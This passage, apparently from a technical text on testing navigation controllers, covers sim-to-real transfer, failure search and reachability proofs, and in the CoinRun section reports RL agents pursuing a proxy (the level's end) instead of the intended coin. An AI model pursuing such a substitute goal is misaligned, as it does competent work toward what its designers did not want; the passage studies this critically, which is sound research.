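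Sliding lets an agent travel effectively while passively touching a wall. If the simulator keeps the part of each movement that runs along the wall, an agent pointing 30 degrees into the wall still advances about 22 cm with every 25 cm step.

Kadian and colleagues tested how well results in simulation predicted results on a real robot. They scanned a 6.5 m by 10 m room with three arrangements of obstacles, reproduced it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine trained agents on the same routes in both, with 405 trials in each. When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles they hit, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

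| Comparison of simulation and reality | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation between SPL scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents, out of 36, in the opposite order by SPL | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and kept the one with the highest correlation, using the same nine agents and the same room. Choosing the best simulator settings this way is subject to the same winner's curse as choosing the best controller. With nine agents, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even before accounting for this selection.

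Their figures for individual agents are also less alarming than their conclusion that policies exploiting sliding "fail disastrously" on real robots. In a larger set of simulated buildings, turning sliding off lowered the SPL of the three agents trained with sliding by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the six trained without it. Yet in the real room, those three agents averaged 0.61 and the other six averaged 0.55. The two groups had also trained with different amounts of noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding, and the room may have had few corners where sliding would help.

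Simulated success rates may all be too high even when they correlate strongly with real ones. An experimenter can correct for this with a small number of paired trials. Suppose a simulated robot succeeds from 90% of 10,000 starts. The experimenter repeats 50 of those starts with the real robot, which succeeds 38 times, compared with 44 in simulation. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 78%, give or take roughly 10 points.

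*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off, which is the safer setting, and counted an episode as a failure after 40 collisions. Rerunning the blind navigation agents with sliding explicitly turned off would show how much of their wall-following depends on it. Simulator sliding can't explain every case, since Zhang and colleagues' four-legged robots also moved along real fences.

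Accurate wall-following may also carry over poorly to longer routes. Kadian and colleagues wrote a program that had a full map, headed straight for the goal, followed the edge of any obstacle in the better direction and never got stuck. Its SPL was 0.46 over all test episodes but only 0.05 on those longer than 10 m. One trained agent scored 0.59 overall and 0.23 on the longer episodes.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

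An agent can act competently in new conditions and still not do what the experimenter wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

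An agent that isn't seeking coins may still collect many by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, 59.13% could look like partial success at finding coins.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was moving right or heading for the end wall, which normally look the same. They made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Training had therefore taught the critic to value the wall and the agent to move right, both as substitutes for the coin.

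The training levels already varied in layout, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the target was near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region of possible target positions was quite large.

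They also proposed a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some target with the path's probability under an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the target's old position was pursuing a target. For an agent that had memorised one route and started somewhere else, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

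A wall-follower that circles an island has a similar problem. Suppose the robot started every training maze beside the wall that contained the exit. Following that wall always led to the exit, just as going right always led to the coin. In a new maze, the robot starts beside a detached pillar 2 m square. It stays 10 cm from the pillar, returns to that distance after every push, and completes a lap every 17 seconds at 0.5 m/s. It passes the test for control of distance but never reaches the exit.

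More varied training may not fix a strategy that fails outside its training conditions. The CoinRun agent received images that showed the coin, so training could teach it to respond to the coin. But a robot with one side sensor and no memory gets the same readings beside an island as beside an outer wall, however many islands its training mazes contain. It would need more information, such as the running total of turns used in the Pledge algorithm.

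### Searching for failures

Random starts are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a controller fails from one start in 10,000, finding a failure takes about 10,000 random trials on average. A directed search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.

A test of how far a strategy carries beyond its training conditions needs a score for how close the robot came to failing, such as its smallest gap from the wall. For example, suppose the critically damped robot starts with its body at the target gap of 5 cm from the wall, but turned slightly towards it. In the linear model, the gap shrinks by at most 18.4 cm for each radian of the initial turn.

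| Initial turn towards the wall | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5.0 cm |
| 5 degrees | 3.4 cm |
| 10 degrees | 1.8 cm |

All three trials succeeded, but the gaps suggest a collision at about 16 degrees. Most searches vary many things at once, including the starting position, layout, delay and wall reflectance. The experimenter can reuse the evolutionary loop for this, evolving a population of test conditions instead of controllers and giving smaller gaps a higher score.

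A failure found this way proves that the controller can fail in that simulation. The failure may still be due to a simulator error or, in noisy trials, bad luck, so the experimenter should repeat the test with new evaluation seeds and, if safe, on the robot.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. It may have become stuck among mildly difficult conditions, or never varied the condition that causes failure. It also gives no upper limit on the failure rate, because its trials aren't a random sample. If a controller succeeds from 300 random starts, its failure rate over the distribution they were drawn from is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Retraining a controller on the failures a search finds can create new ones, so the retrained controller needs a new search.

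### Proving that a region is safe

For small controllers, an experimenter can sometimes prove that the controller won't fail anywhere within a stated range of conditions. Reachability analysis starts from a set of starting conditions and calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach from them. If that region never touches a wall, the robot cannot collide with one from any of those starting conditions.

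The linear model is simple enough to do this by hand. Let x₀ be the initial error in distance and h₀ the initial heading. Without disturbances, the error after t seconds is

x₀(1 + t)e^(−t) + v·h₀·t·e^(−t)

The factor (1 + t)e^(−t) never exceeds 1, and t·e^(−t) never exceeds 0.368. Suppose that uneven wheels also turn the robot at a changing rate that never exceeds c. This adds at most c/a, the same error that a constant rate c would cause. At 0.5 m/s, the total error in metres is therefore never more than

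|x₀| + 0.184|h₀| + c/a

For starts within 1 cm and 5 degrees of the target, and a disturbance of up to 0.02 radians per second, this gives 1 + 1.6 + 1 = 3.6 cm, so the robot always stays at least 1.4 cm from the wall. The result covers every start and every pattern of disturbance within these limits, which no number of trials could do. A full proof would also include a small allowance for approximating sin h as h.

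A neural network has no such simple formula, so the analysis calculates the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a unit subtracts one input from twice another, and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the two inputs are always equal, the true range is only 0.4 to 0.6, but a method that treats them separately still gives 0.2 to 0.8. These overestimates accumulate from step to step, and the calculated region may eventually touch a wall that no real path would reach. The analysis then can't establish whether the controller is safe.

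Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but requires more computation. Dividing distance and heading into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 pieces. If the controller also has ten memory values, dividing each of those into ten intervals multiplies the number of pieces by ten billion. This simple approach would be infeasible for the blind agents, whose memory has 3,072 values.

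A proof also applies only to the model it analyses. If the model assumes that the EyeBot's readings always fall as a wall gets closer, an experimenter could correctly prove that a program is safe in the model even though it hits walls on the real robot. A program proved safe may also fail at its task. For example, an experimenter could prove that the robot circling the pillar will never touch it, but that robot will never find the exit.
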